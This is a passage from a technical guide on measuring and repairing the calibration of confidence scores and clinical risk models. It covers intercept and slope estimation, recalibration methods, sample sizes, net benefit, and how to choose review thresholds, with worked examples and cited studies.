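To estimate *a* and *b*, an analyst needs labelled cases that were not used to build the score. These cases should include a random sample of those the system would handle alone, because ordinary reviews produce labels only for low-scoring cases. The analyst then fits the model twice. The first fit estimates both *a* and *b*, and its *b* is the calibration slope. The second fixes *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*, which is the calibration intercept. Statistical software fixes *b* at 1 by entering the log-odds of the score as an "offset".

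With *b* fixed at 1, the fitted *a* is the shift in log-odds that makes the average corrected score equal the share of right outputs, so it measures calibration-in-the-large. The *a* from the first fit doesn't measure this because it depends on the slope, and it can be far from zero even when the average score is almost exactly right.

A worked example in the guide to CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, fits a logistic regression to 1,000 synthetic cases and tests it on 500 new ones from the same process. The calibration intercept is 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.44), and the calibration slope is 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98). The predictions are somewhat too low on average and too extreme, but 500 cases are too few to tell whether the error in spread is serious or trivial.

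Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first replace them with values such as 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of values affects the slope, because a wrong output at 0.999999 pulls it down much more than a wrong output at 0.99.

| Result | What it means for a confidence score | Common causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept below 0 | Scores are too high on average | Harder cases than in the training data |
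| Intercept above 0 | Scores are too low on average | Easier cases than in the training data |
| Slope below 1 | Scores are too extreme | Overfitting, or a temperature setting that is too low |
| Slope above 1 | Scores are too close together | Underfitting, or a temperature setting that is too high |

In the equation, a positive intercept *a* means the predictions are too low. For example, if the average score is 0.80 and 90% of the outputs are right, *a* has to be positive to close the gap. Both *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) and *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) incorrectly state that a positive intercept means the predictions are too high.

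The calibration slope causes similar confusion. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) reports a slope of 2.06 on new patients and describes the estimates as overconfident, but a slope above 1 means that they were too close together. The slope can't show whether the estimates were also too high on average, but they may have been, because 50.6% of the training patients developed Alzheimer's disease, compared with 17.8% of the new ones.

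Medical papers usually report the intercept for the risk of illness. Confidence in a "not ill" label is one minus that risk, so its intercept has the opposite sign and its slope is the same. For example, an intercept of −2 for risk becomes +2 for confidence in "not ill".

### Errors of level

Suppose *a* = −1 and *b* = 1. Since *e*⁻¹ is about 0.37, the true odds are 37% of the score's odds. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 3.3 to 1 and outputs with that score are right 77% of the time. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, leaving such an output unreviewed is as bad, on average, as 2.3 reviews. The true probability reaches 0.90 when the score's odds are 24.5 to 1, which is a score of 0.96. A team that keeps the uncorrected scores should therefore move its review threshold from 0.90 to 0.96.

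A change in the base rate, the overall share of cases with the outcome, can produce this kind of error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill equal the odds in the population multiplied by a factor for the strength of the patient's evidence. If illness becomes rarer but ill and healthy patients look the same as before, every patient's odds fall by the same proportion. The intercept should then equal the change in the log-odds of the base rate, and the slope should stay at 1.

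This rule does well on two real data sets analysed in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026). In a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used to develop the models died or became dependent, compared with 55% of those used to test them. The rule predicts an intercept of −1.2, and the median intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5. For sepsis, the rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, so the rule predicts +1.5, and the median intercepts were between +1.2 and +1.5. Logistic regression and neural networks had the same problem.

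Developers can also cause a level error on purpose. When an outcome is rare, they often train on extra copies of the cases that have it (oversampling) or make errors on those cases count for more (class weighting). Either method multiplies the odds that the model learns to assign to the outcome.

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) used both the intercept and the slope in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. Their model reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the risk that the heart is pumping weakly. Patients above a cutoff would get an ultrasound scan to confirm or rule out the condition. The test used 4,092 patients from three sites not used in training. The condition was present in 8.72% of them, but the mean predicted risk was 28.4%. The intercept was −2.01 and the slope was 1.06,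 so the predicted risks were far too high but had about the right spread.

The paper attributes the error in the predicted risks to oversampling and class weighting, but its figures point to another cause as well. Positive cases made up 22.5% of the training set before either adjustment, compared with 8.72% of the test patients, which adds 1.11 to the predicted log-odds. Doubling the positive cases adds another 0.69, and a class weight of 1.52 adds 0.42. The sum is 2.2, close to the measured error of 2.01, and half of it comes from the higher share of positive cases in the original training set. Removing the oversampling and weighting would therefore not have been enough to correct the risks.

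Ozek and colleagues corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's score. They fitted it on 3,295 patients from the training sites and applied it to the test patients. The mean predicted risk fell to 8.6%, the intercept became 0.02 and the slope 0.99. The Brier score improved from 0.121 to 0.061, while the AUROC stayed at 0.878. The correction worked well on the test patients partly because the two groups had almost the same base rate (8.71% and 8.72%). At a hospital with a different base rate, the corrected risks would probably be wrong again.

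The repair did not change who would be sent for a scan, because the cutoff moved along with the scale. Before and after the repair, the model flagged about 1,000 patients, including 290 of the 357 with the condition. The original cutoff was a predicted risk of 0.45, which corresponds to a true risk of about 10%, going by the intercept alone. If a hospital installed the repaired scores but left the cutoff at 0.45, it would flag only patients whose original score was above about 0.86, and it would miss many more cases.

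Recalibration changes decisions when the cutoff should stay fixed, as it sometimes should. In the test on 894 women described by Van Calster and colleagues, ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, and it underestimated the risk of cancer. Going by the intercept alone, a predicted risk of 10% meant a true risk of about 20%. The 10% cutoff comes from weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation, so it applies to the true risk, and recalibration puts more women above it.

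Recalibrating ADNEX raised the share of cancers the model caught and lowered the share of benign tumours it classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because it weights both kinds of mistake equally, so anyone judging the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it.

Base rates alone don't always predict the intercept. Gehringer, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models*, tested a model of how patients with rheumatoid arthritis respond to the drug methotrexate. When comparing patients who reached low disease activity with those who did not, the intercept was 0.00 in the original data and 0.53 in new patients. They suggest that a difference in how common the outcomes were could explain this, but the ratio of the first group to the second changed only from 46:45 to 45:40, or about 0.1 in log-odds.

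More likely, the new patients were sicker, so the model predicted worse results for them, but they responded about as well as the original patients. A team that knows its new base rate can use it for a first correction but still has to measure the intercept on labelled cases.

### Errors of spread

Scores can be right on average and still be dangerous to act on. Suppose the free fit gives *a* = 0.693 and *b* = 0.5, so the true odds are twice the square root of the odds implied by the score. The system scores 1,000 cases at 0.60 and 2,000 at 0.95.

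Of the cases scored 0.60, 71.0% are right, which is odds of 2.45 to 1 compared with the score's 1.5 to 1. Of those scored 0.95, 89.7% are right, which is odds of 8.7 to 1 compared with the score's 19 to 1. Yet over all 3,000 cases, the average score is 83.3% and 83.5% are right, and the calibration intercept, fitted with the slope fixed at 1, is only 0.01. A manager who checked only the averages and the intercept would conclude that the score was fine.

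With a review threshold of 0.90, people review the 1,000 cases scored 0.60 and the system handles the other 2,000 alone. It gets about 206 of those 2,000 wrong (10.3%), while the scores imply 100 errors (5%). If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, this policy is worse than checking everything by the equivalent of about 60 reviews, although the scores imply that it is better by 1,000.

The errors cancel because scores below 0.80 are too low and scores above it are too high. The table shows what happens at other scores for this slope and for a milder slope of 0.8. In both cases, *a* is chosen so that a score of 0.80 is exactly right.

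| Score | Error rate implied by the score | True error rate, slope 0.8 | True error rate, slope 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 40% | 35.4% | 29.0% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

A low slope does the most damage at high scores, where systems act without human review. At a slope of 0.5, the true error rate is 1.4 times the rate implied by a score of 0.90, but 16 times the rate implied by a score of 0.999. The scores that are too low belong mostly to cases that people review anyway, so they don't offset the extra errors among unreviewed cases.

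Raising the threshold also lowers the error rate by less than the scores imply. At high scores and a slope of 0.5, the true error rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate the score implies. Halving the true error rate therefore requires a score with about a quarter of the implied error rate.

The usual cause of a low slope is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and becomes too sure of them. In a 2016 simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a logistic regression developed on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 when tested on 10,000 new ones, while one developed on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00. *X-CAL* (Goldstein, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which deeper and wider neural networks were also often overconfident.

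Ebrahim's simulations, in which every patient's true risk is known, show how much data it can take to avoid this. With 200 training patients and an outcome that affects 10% of them, a logistic regression designed for small samples had median slopes between 0.72 and 0.75. To pass the test for weak calibration, a model needed an average predicted risk within one percentage point of the truth, and an intercept and slope within 0.1 of their ideal values. Even with 3,000 training patients, the method passed in only about three-quarters of samples.

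A software setting can also cause an error of spread. Ebrahim tested TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained on simulated tables of data. By default, it divides its logits by a temperature of 0.9. For a model with two possible outcomes, this multiplies the log-odds by 1.11, so the slope should be about 0.9 if the model is otherwise well calibrated. With large training samples, the median slope settled near 0.9, and it was close to 1 after Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1.0. With 3,000 training patients and a 10% outcome rate, the change raised the share of samples that passed the test for weak calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%. A team that buys a model should therefore find out its default temperature.

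### Repairs, from simplest to most complex

Van Calster and colleagues list three repairs in order of complexity. Each one fixes more than the one before, but changes more of the model.

**Adjusting the intercept** means adding the calibration intercept to the log-odds of every score. This corrects the average level but does not change the spread. It would have fixed most of the error in the ECG model but would do almost nothing for the 3,000 cases in the spread example, where the intercept is already 0.01.

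**Recalibrating the intercept and slope** replaces the original log-odds with *a* + *b* × the original log-odds, where *a* and *b* come from the free fit. In the spread example, this changes 0.95 to 0.897 and 0.60 to 0.710. The first group then falls below a threshold of 0.90, so people review it. Van Calster and colleagues describe this repair as similar to Platt scaling.

**Refitting** estimates the model's coefficients again on new data. For a neural network, the equivalent is further training. Unlike the simpler repairs, refitting can improve the ranking, because it can change the order of the cases. It is needed when the model gives some inputs too much weight and others too little, because a single slope can't correct both. Gehringer and colleagues first recalibrated the arthritis model and then refitted it.

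Temperature scaling fits between the first two repairs. With two outcomes, it is the recalibration model with *a* fixed at 0 and *b* equal to 1/*T*, so it moves every score towards or away from 0.5. This works well if the scores are accurate near 0.5 and too extreme farther away on both sides.

In the spread example, the scores are correct at 0.80 instead. The best-fitting temperature is about 1.3, which lowers 0.95 to 0.906, close to the true 0.897. But it also lowers 0.60 to 0.577, further from the true 0.710. Because 0.906 remains above the review threshold, the system would still handle those 2,000 cases without review, although reviewing them would cost slightly less. Platt scaling avoids both problems but requires estimating one more parameter.

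The same property explains why TabICLv2's average predicted risk was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points too low when only 3% of patients had the outcome and the model had 3,000 patients to learn from. A temperature of 0.9 increases the spread by moving scores away from 0.5. When almost all risks are small, this lowers almost all of them, so the average level falls too.

### How many labelled cases to collect

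Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the intercept and slope. For a confidence score, this means at least 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. Wrong outputs are usually scarcer. A random sample needs about 2,000 labelled cases to contain 100 errors if the system is right 95% of the time, and about 5,000 if it is right 98% of the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' panel of 1,000 cases was large enough for occupation codes because the program disagreed with the experts on 257 cases.

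If a model is wrong on 100 of the 2,000 cases it scored around 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such cases runs from about 4.1% to 6.0%. If it is wrong on 10 of 200, the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.1%, which is too wide to tell whether its accuracy at that score is 95%.

Small samples can also make a good model look bad. Van Calster and colleagues developed a model on 10,000 patients, and its slope was 1.00 in a large test. When they tested it on just 100 patients, the estimated slope was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.27. A team that relied on this estimate would have adjusted a score that needed no correction.

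Ebrahim found that recalibrating one model's intercept and slope on 100 patients increased the average gap between its predicted risks and the true ones from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The outcome affected 10% of patients, so those 100 would have included about 10 events.

Recalibration on 500 patients worked much better when the initial error was large. In the stroke data, it reduced the gap between predicted and observed risks from 20–22 points to 1.4–2.3, and in the sepsis data from 12–14 points to 2.5–3.3. But for most models that had already learned from 3,000 patients in the same population, it increased the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

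Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients. It can fit any rising curve, so it can follow chance variation in the data. With a few hundred labelled cases, the simpler repairs are safer.

Ebrahim recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the training sample was small or the population has changed. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, 500 patients include only about 50 events, half the recommended minimum for estimating the intercept and slope. Fifty events can be enough to correct a large error in the average level, but they are too few to show that the recalibrated score is accurate.

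The repaired score also needs a test on fresh cases. Platt scaling is a logistic regression, so the repaired score has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition on the cases used to fit it, as *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) explains.

### What the slope and intercept miss

Many researchers report only the slope. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope". In 17 of them, the slope was the only measure of calibration. Stevens and Poppe point out that Cox, in his 1958 article, called the slope a measure of "spread" and did not use the word "calibration". They prefer a name such as "the Cox slope".

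They show the problem with a formula that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at home and in the clinic. On new patients, the slope was 1.015. When they added 30 mmHg to every prediction, the formula overestimated the difference for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mmHg, but the slope was still 1.015. The ECG model is a real example, with a slope of 1.06 and an average predicted risk more than three times too high.

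Stevens and Poppe also used results from a model for deep vein thrombosis that other researchers had tested in 12 data sets. The slope had almost no correlation with the ratio of expected to observed cases (0.016), but a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC. This makes sense because if the predictors separate patients less well in a new hospital, the model's predictions are too far apart for the patients there. Twelve data sets for one model are not much evidence for a general rule, but they illustrate that a slope can be uninformative about the average level.

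The slope still matters for calibration. In the spread example, the average is almost perfect, but the unreviewed cases contain twice the implied number of errors, and the slope reveals the problem. In a later conference abstract, *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, Stevens and Poppe propose that calibration and discrimination (the medical term for ranking) are not strictly separate, which would explain why different papers assign spread to one or the other. A report should always give the slope together with the intercept.

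*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, recommends reporting both numbers with confidence intervals, along with the ratio of observed to expected events and a calibration plot. For a confidence score, that ratio is more useful when calculated for errors than for right outputs. If the average score is 0.95 and 90% of the outputs are right, the ratio for right outputs is about 0.95, which looks harmless. The ratio for errors is 2, because 10% of the outputs are wrong and the scores predicted 5%.

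The guide advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in groups of patients, because its result depends on the grouping and the sample size and doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration. Ebrahim recommends other statistical tests, including Cox's test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. But in Ebrahim's own results, passing a test was weak evidence of good calibration. Of the models that failed Cox's test, were recalibrated and then passed a second test, only about half were adequately calibrated. Confidence intervals are more useful for a review policy because they show how large an error the data still allow.

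A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be poorly calibrated, as in the earlier biomarker simulation. Goldstein and colleagues drew similar examples, using an ordinary straight-line fit, for models that predict when an event will happen. If scores are too high in one range and too low in the ranges on either side, the errors can cancel in both the average and the slope.

An error of this kind at the review threshold can make the policy harmful even when the intercept and slope are perfect. A flexible calibration curve can reveal the error, but Van Calster and colleagues recommend having at least 200 events and 200 non-events to draw one, twice as many as for the intercept and slope.

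## Checking the score at the review threshold

In this example, a score has a perfect intercept and slope but is wrong at the review threshold. A system gives 3,000 cases one of three scores, with 1,000 cases at each score.

| Score | Share right | Errors implied by the score | Actual errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 500 | 520 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9878 | 0.9678 | 12.2 | 32.2 |

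A logistic recalibration model gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if two sums over the cases are zero. The first is the sum of outcome minus score, which averages −0.02, +0.04 and −0.02 in the three sets and so cancels. The second multiplies each difference by the log-odds of the score, which are 0, 2.197 and 4.394, giving 0.04 × 2.197 − 0.02 × 4.394, which is also zero. The average score and the overall accuracy are both 79.6%, so the score passes every check of level and spread.

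If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, the review threshold is 0.98 and the system acts alone only on the top set of 1,000 cases. The scores imply that its errors there will be as bad as 610 reviews, fewer than the 1,000 reviews it avoids. In fact the errors are as bad as 1,610 reviews, so reviewing every case would have been better.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a medical model with a similar problem. The model predicts which patients with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will develop large aneurysms in the heart's arteries. After recalibration, the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 and the calibration slope was 0.94. But the model still overestimated high risks, and at risk thresholds above 0.28 it was no better than treating nobody. The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the slope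 ran from 0.43 to 1.46.

### Calibration curves and running sums

A flexible calibration curve estimates the share of correct outputs at each score without assuming a straight-line relationship in log-odds. With only three distinct scores, an analyst can calculate each share directly. Real scores often take thousands of values, so the analyst uses a smoothing method such as loess, which estimates the share at a given score from cases with similar scores and gives the nearest ones the most weight. For a review policy, the curve matters most near the threshold.

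Calibration curves need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues tested a correct model on simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 patients, about half of whom had the event. In small samples the curves often strayed far from the diagonal, and they varied more than the calibration slope did. This result is the basis for the recommended minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events. To include 200 errors, a random sample needs about 4,000 labelled cases at 95% accuracy and 10,000 at 98%.

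Even a sample of that size may contain few cases near a high threshold. A team that already knows its threshold can label extra cases near it. In the three-set example, a team that labelled all 1,000 cases in the top set would find about 32 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 4.5% for the error rate. That interval excludes the 2% error rate that the policy allows.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, propose a test that needs no smoothing or bins. Applied to a confidence score, it has four steps:

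1. Sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Keep a running sum of the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the score. If the score is moderately calibrated, this sum wanders randomly around zero.
3. Test whether the final sum is too far from zero, which would mean that the average level is wrong.
4. Subtract the drift towards that final value, test whether the largest remaining deviation is too big, and combine the two results.

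In simulations, this test usually detected miscalibration more often than an earlier one based only on the largest running sum. It can also detect curved errors that Cox's test of the intercept and slope tends to miss.

But a test of the whole range can miss a calibration error at the top. In the three-set example, the running sum falls to −20, rises to +20 and returns to 0. With 3,000 cases, chance alone often produces swings that large, and the combined p-value is about 0.5. Almost all of the random variation comes from the two lower sets. Within the top set, 32 errors where the scores imply 12 would almost never happen by chance. A team that cares about one threshold should test the cases above it separately.

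### Net benefit and the no-harm proof

Medical researchers often evaluate a threshold by its *net benefit*. This is the share of all patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of selected patients who have the condition, FP (false positives) is the number who don't, and *t* is the risk threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/4, so one true positive is worth four false positives.

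In a review policy, "selecting for treatment" corresponds to letting the system act alone, and "having the condition" corresponds to being right. Each unreviewed output saves one review, but a wrong one also lets an error through. If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, each wrong output causes a net loss of 49 reviews, which equals *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold of 0.98. Net benefit is therefore the number of reviews saved per case, compared with reviewing everything. For the three sets it is (967.8 − 49 × 32.2)/3,000, or about −0.20.

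Van Calster and colleagues (2016) also used net benefit to prove that a moderately calibrated model does no worse, on average, than treating everyone or no one. Hoessly (2026) simplifies the proof in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. For a review policy, these two defaults correspond to reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose a group of cases has accuracy *A*. If the system acts alone on them, each adds *A* − (1 − *A*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) to the total on average, which simplifies to (*A* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive if *A* is above *t* and negative if it is below.
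2. Under moderate calibration, the accuracy of the unreviewed cases equals their average score, which is at least *t*. Acting alone on them therefore does no worse than reviewing everything.
3. The accuracy of the cases below the threshold also equals their average score, which is less than *t*. Acting alone on them as well would lower the total, so the policy does no worse than reviewing nothing.

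Hoessly points out that the argument uses only two facts about the data. The policy beats reviewing everything exactly when the model's accuracy on the unreviewed cases is above *t*, and it beats reviewing nothing exactly when the model's accuracy on the cases sent to people is below *t*. Moderate calibration guarantees both conditions, but a miscalibrated score can also meet them.

This makes the guarantee easy to check, because a team only has to estimate the accuracy on each side of the threshold. In the three-set example, the accuracy below the threshold is 71%, so reviewing those cases is worthwhile. The accuracy above it is 96.8%, which is less than the required 98%.

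### What the guarantee leaves open

A policy can beat both defaults and still be far from the best one. Suppose an error is as bad as 12.5 reviews, so the threshold is 0.92. In the three-set example, people then review the 1,000 cases scored 0.90. But 94% of those outputs are right, so skipping these reviews would leave 60 errors, which are only as bad as 750 reviews. The policy therefore beats both defaults but wastes the equivalent of 250 reviews. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues make the same point about medical models in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. They recommend considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully raise net benefit, even if the model already beats both defaults.

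A moderately calibrated score may not be the best one available. Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model that predicted overly extreme risks and did worse than a default at some thresholds. Recalibrating it with a flexible curve removed the harm, but the true model, which gave the correct risk for every combination of predictors, had an even higher net benefit. A constant score, such as 0.743 for every occupation code, also meets the guarantee, because it always leads to one of the two defaults.

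Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, pointed out in 2024 that a score can be calibrated overall and still be uninformative for a particular decision or have worse errors in some groups. Hoessly also notes that a moderately calibrated model can do worse than a default within a subgroup.

### How much miscalibration costs

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) measured how miscalibration affects net benefit. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, starting with perfectly calibrated risks and then changing the calibration intercept or slope. This didn't change how patients ranked by risk, so any loss of net benefit came from the risk values alone. They ran the simulations for outcomes that affected 1%, 20% and 70% of patients.

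Miscalibration reduced net benefit throughout. The loss was smaller if the model ranked patients well or if the threshold was close to the event rate. In some cases the model became worse than a default, and the direction of the error determined which one:

| Error in the risks | When it could make the model worse than a default |
| --- | --- |
| Too high | Thresholds above the event rate (worse than treating no one) |
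| Too low | Thresholds below the event rate (worse than treating everyone) |
| Too extreme | Both of the above |
| Too close together | Never |

For a confidence score, the event rate is the system's overall accuracy. If a system is right 90% of the time and the threshold is 0.98, overconfidence can make the policy worse than reviewing everything. Underconfidence only sends too many cases to people, because outputs scored above 0.98 are then right even more often than their scores imply. If the threshold is below the overall accuracy, underconfidence is the dangerous error, because people may review cases that would have been better left unreviewed.

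Scores that are too close together are safe for a similar reason. High scores are too low and low scores are too high, so a case whose score is still far enough from the average to cross the threshold belongs on that side of it.

Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes of men treated for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery has no benefit. They developed it on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where the slope was 0.53. The model was harmful at both low and high thresholds, as the simulations would suggest. It was worse than classifying every patient as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than classifying none as benign at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm, but they fitted the correction on the same Indiana patients, so it looks better than it would on new ones.

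The NICE Framingham model is another example. It overestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease, which affected 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men in the test population, and this made the model harmful to use at thresholds of about 20% (the traditional cutoff) and higher.

### Calibration measures built for decisions

A developer may not know which threshold each user will choose, so several recent measures try to summarise in one number how much a user could lose by trusting the score. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) say that a small value of such a number should guarantee good decisions, and that the value should be estimable from a limited sample.

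Expected calibration error (ECE), calculated separately at every distinct score, meets the first requirement. For any threshold, the avoidable loss per case is at most the ECE multiplied by the loss from an error. In the three-set example, the ECE is 0.027, so if an error is as bad as 50 reviews, the avoidable loss is at most 1.33 reviews per case. The actual figure is 0.20. The bound is useless here because reviewing everything takes only 1 review per case. When errors are much worse than reviews, the ECE must be very small for the bound to be useful.

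ECE fails the second requirement. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate this with perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each score occurs only once in a sample, and its outcome is either 0 or 1, so every score is at least 1/3 away from its outcome. The ECE measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/3, however large the sample, although the true ECE is zero. Binning the scores avoids this, but the result then depends on the bins. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every possible data source only if its scores are mostly limited to a finite set of values. Platt scaling can't give this guarantee because its output varies smoothly.

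Distance from calibration has the opposite fault. It measures how far the scores are, on average, from the nearest set of perfectly calibrated scores. It can be estimated reliably, but scores with a tiny distance can still lead to terrible decisions. Suppose a system gets 750 of 1,000 outputs right, and scores the right ones 0.749 and the wrong ones 0.751. Changing every score to 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.001. But if people review every output scored below 0.75, they review all the right outputs and the system acts alone on all the wrong ones.

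Rossellini and colleagues propose *cutoff calibration error* as a compromise. To calculate it, one takes a range of scores, adds up outcome minus score for the cases in that range, and divides by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest absolute value that any range produces:

cutoff calibration error = max over ranges *I* of |average of (*Y* − *S*) × 1{*S* in *I*}|

*Y* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, *S* is the score, and the last factor is 1 for cases inside the range and 0 for the rest. In the distance example, the range containing only 0.751 gives 0.25 × 0.751, or 0.19, so this measure detects the problem. For the three sets, the measure is 40/3,000, or 0.013, which comes from the middle set.

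A monotone rule switches between review and letting the model act alone at a single score. Per case, such a rule can save at most twice the cutoff calibration error multiplied by the cost of an error. Limiting this guarantee to monotone rules is sensible, since few teams would skip review only for outputs scoring between 0.2 and 0.5.

Estimating it accurately can still take a lot of data. Rossellini and colleagues prove that an estimate from *n* labelled cases is within about 22/√*n* of the truth with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.22 for 10,000 cases, and lowering it to 0.01 would take about 5 million. Typical errors should be smaller because the bound covers the worst possible data. Still, a team with one known threshold will learn more from labelling cases on either side of that threshold.

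The same caution applies to their result on recalibration. They prove that isotonic regression achieves a low cutoff calibration error given enough data, while Platt scaling may not, even with unlimited data. This is consistent with Ebrahim's finding that isotonic regression did worst with 100 or 500 patients. At 500 cases, their bound doesn't limit the error, because it is above 1, the highest value the measure can take. With enough data, isotonic regression is better if the true curve has an unusual shape.

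Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone rules are too narrow a comparison. They want a guarantee on full *swap regret*, which is how much a user could have gained in hindsight by replacing each action with another, for instance by reviewing wherever they had acted alone. Their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), works roughly like this:

1. Choose a grid of evenly spaced scores, such as multiples of 1/16.
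2. Randomly round each score to the grid point just above or below it, so that it stays the same on average.
3. Calculate an approximation to the largest swap regret that any decision based on the rounded scores could have, allowing for the rounding.
4. Choose the grid for which this loss and the grid's spacing are about equal.

The user must also round the scores before acting on them. If decisions have payoffs between 0 and 1, the swap regret is then at most four times the SCDL.

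| Measure | What a small value guarantees | How fast the sampling error shrinks with *T* cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE at every distinct score | Good decisions at any threshold | It may not shrink |
| ECE in bins | Low swap regret, if users also round to the bins | 1/*T*^(1/3) |
| Distance from calibration | Nothing about decisions at a threshold | 1/√*T* |
| Cutoff calibration error | No monotone rule would be much better | 1/√*T* |
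| SCDL | Low swap regret, if users also round | Almost 1/√*T* |

SCDL adds little for an ordinary review policy, which has only two actions. The possible swaps are to review everything, review nothing or reverse every decision. If the policy beats the first two, reversing it can't beat it either, so a policy has no swap regret exactly when it passes the no-harm test. Cutoff calibration error already limits swap regret when there are few actions, though its guarantee weakens as their number grows. SCDL would be more useful if an organisation chose among many actions, such as several depths of review.

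Rounding also causes problems at high thresholds. With an SCDL of 0.1, scores are rounded to sixteenths, so a score of 0.97 is randomly rounded to either 0.9375 or 1. At a threshold of 0.98, about half of the outputs with that score would round up to 1 and skip review.

### Choosing a threshold when some miscalibration is expected

A team may have too few labels to correct its score but still have an idea of how wrong the score could be. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold has the smallest worst-case regret in that situation, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

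Suppose that the true probability is within *α* of every score, and that *t* is the ideal threshold for a calibrated score. Consider an output with score *s*:

- If the system acts alone, the worst case is a true probability of *s* − *α*. The loss is the cost of an error multiplied by *t* − (*s* − *α*).
- If a person reviews it, the worst case is a true probability of *s* + *α*, or 1 if that sum is above 1. The loss is the cost of an error multiplied by that probability minus *t*.

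The safest threshold is the score at which these losses are equal. If *s* + *α* is below 1, that score is *t*, so the threshold doesn't change. If *s* + *α* is above 1, the harm from an unnecessary review is limited because the true probability can't exceed 1, but the harm from an error isn't. The safest threshold then rises to *s* = 2*t* − (1 − *α*). Once *α* reaches 2 × (1 − *t*), the safest policy is to review everything.

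| Largest expected error in the score | Safest threshold if *t* = 0.90 | Safest threshold if *t* = 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | Review everything |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | Review everything |

The largest error in the three-set example is 0.04, so at a threshold of 0.98 the rule leads to reviewing everything, which is the best policy there. Much larger errors are acceptable at a threshold of 0.90. If a team knows only the ECE, the adjustment is stricter, because the whole error could be concentrated among the cases above the threshold. At *t* = 0.98, an ECE of 0.021 is enough to result in reviewing everything.

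Rothblum and Yona tested the approach on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicts death within six months. Adjusting the threshold helped when the model was trained on few patients. With more training data, adjusting for a large assumed error greatly reduced net benefit. Adjusting for the largest error at any score often reduced it too, even when they used the error measured on the test patients, because that error came from a range of scores with few patients. Adjusting for the ECE gave a small gain.

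The method is therefore best as a temporary precaution, because it depends on a guess about *α*. At a threshold of 0.98, choosing 0.02 or 0.04 for *α* determines whether the system ever acts alone. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) instead examines which weaker forms of calibration are enough. It finds that users who want to limit their worst-case loss can trust forecasts that meet a condition called decision calibration, even if the forecasts aren't fully calibrated.

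### Measuring the error rate directly

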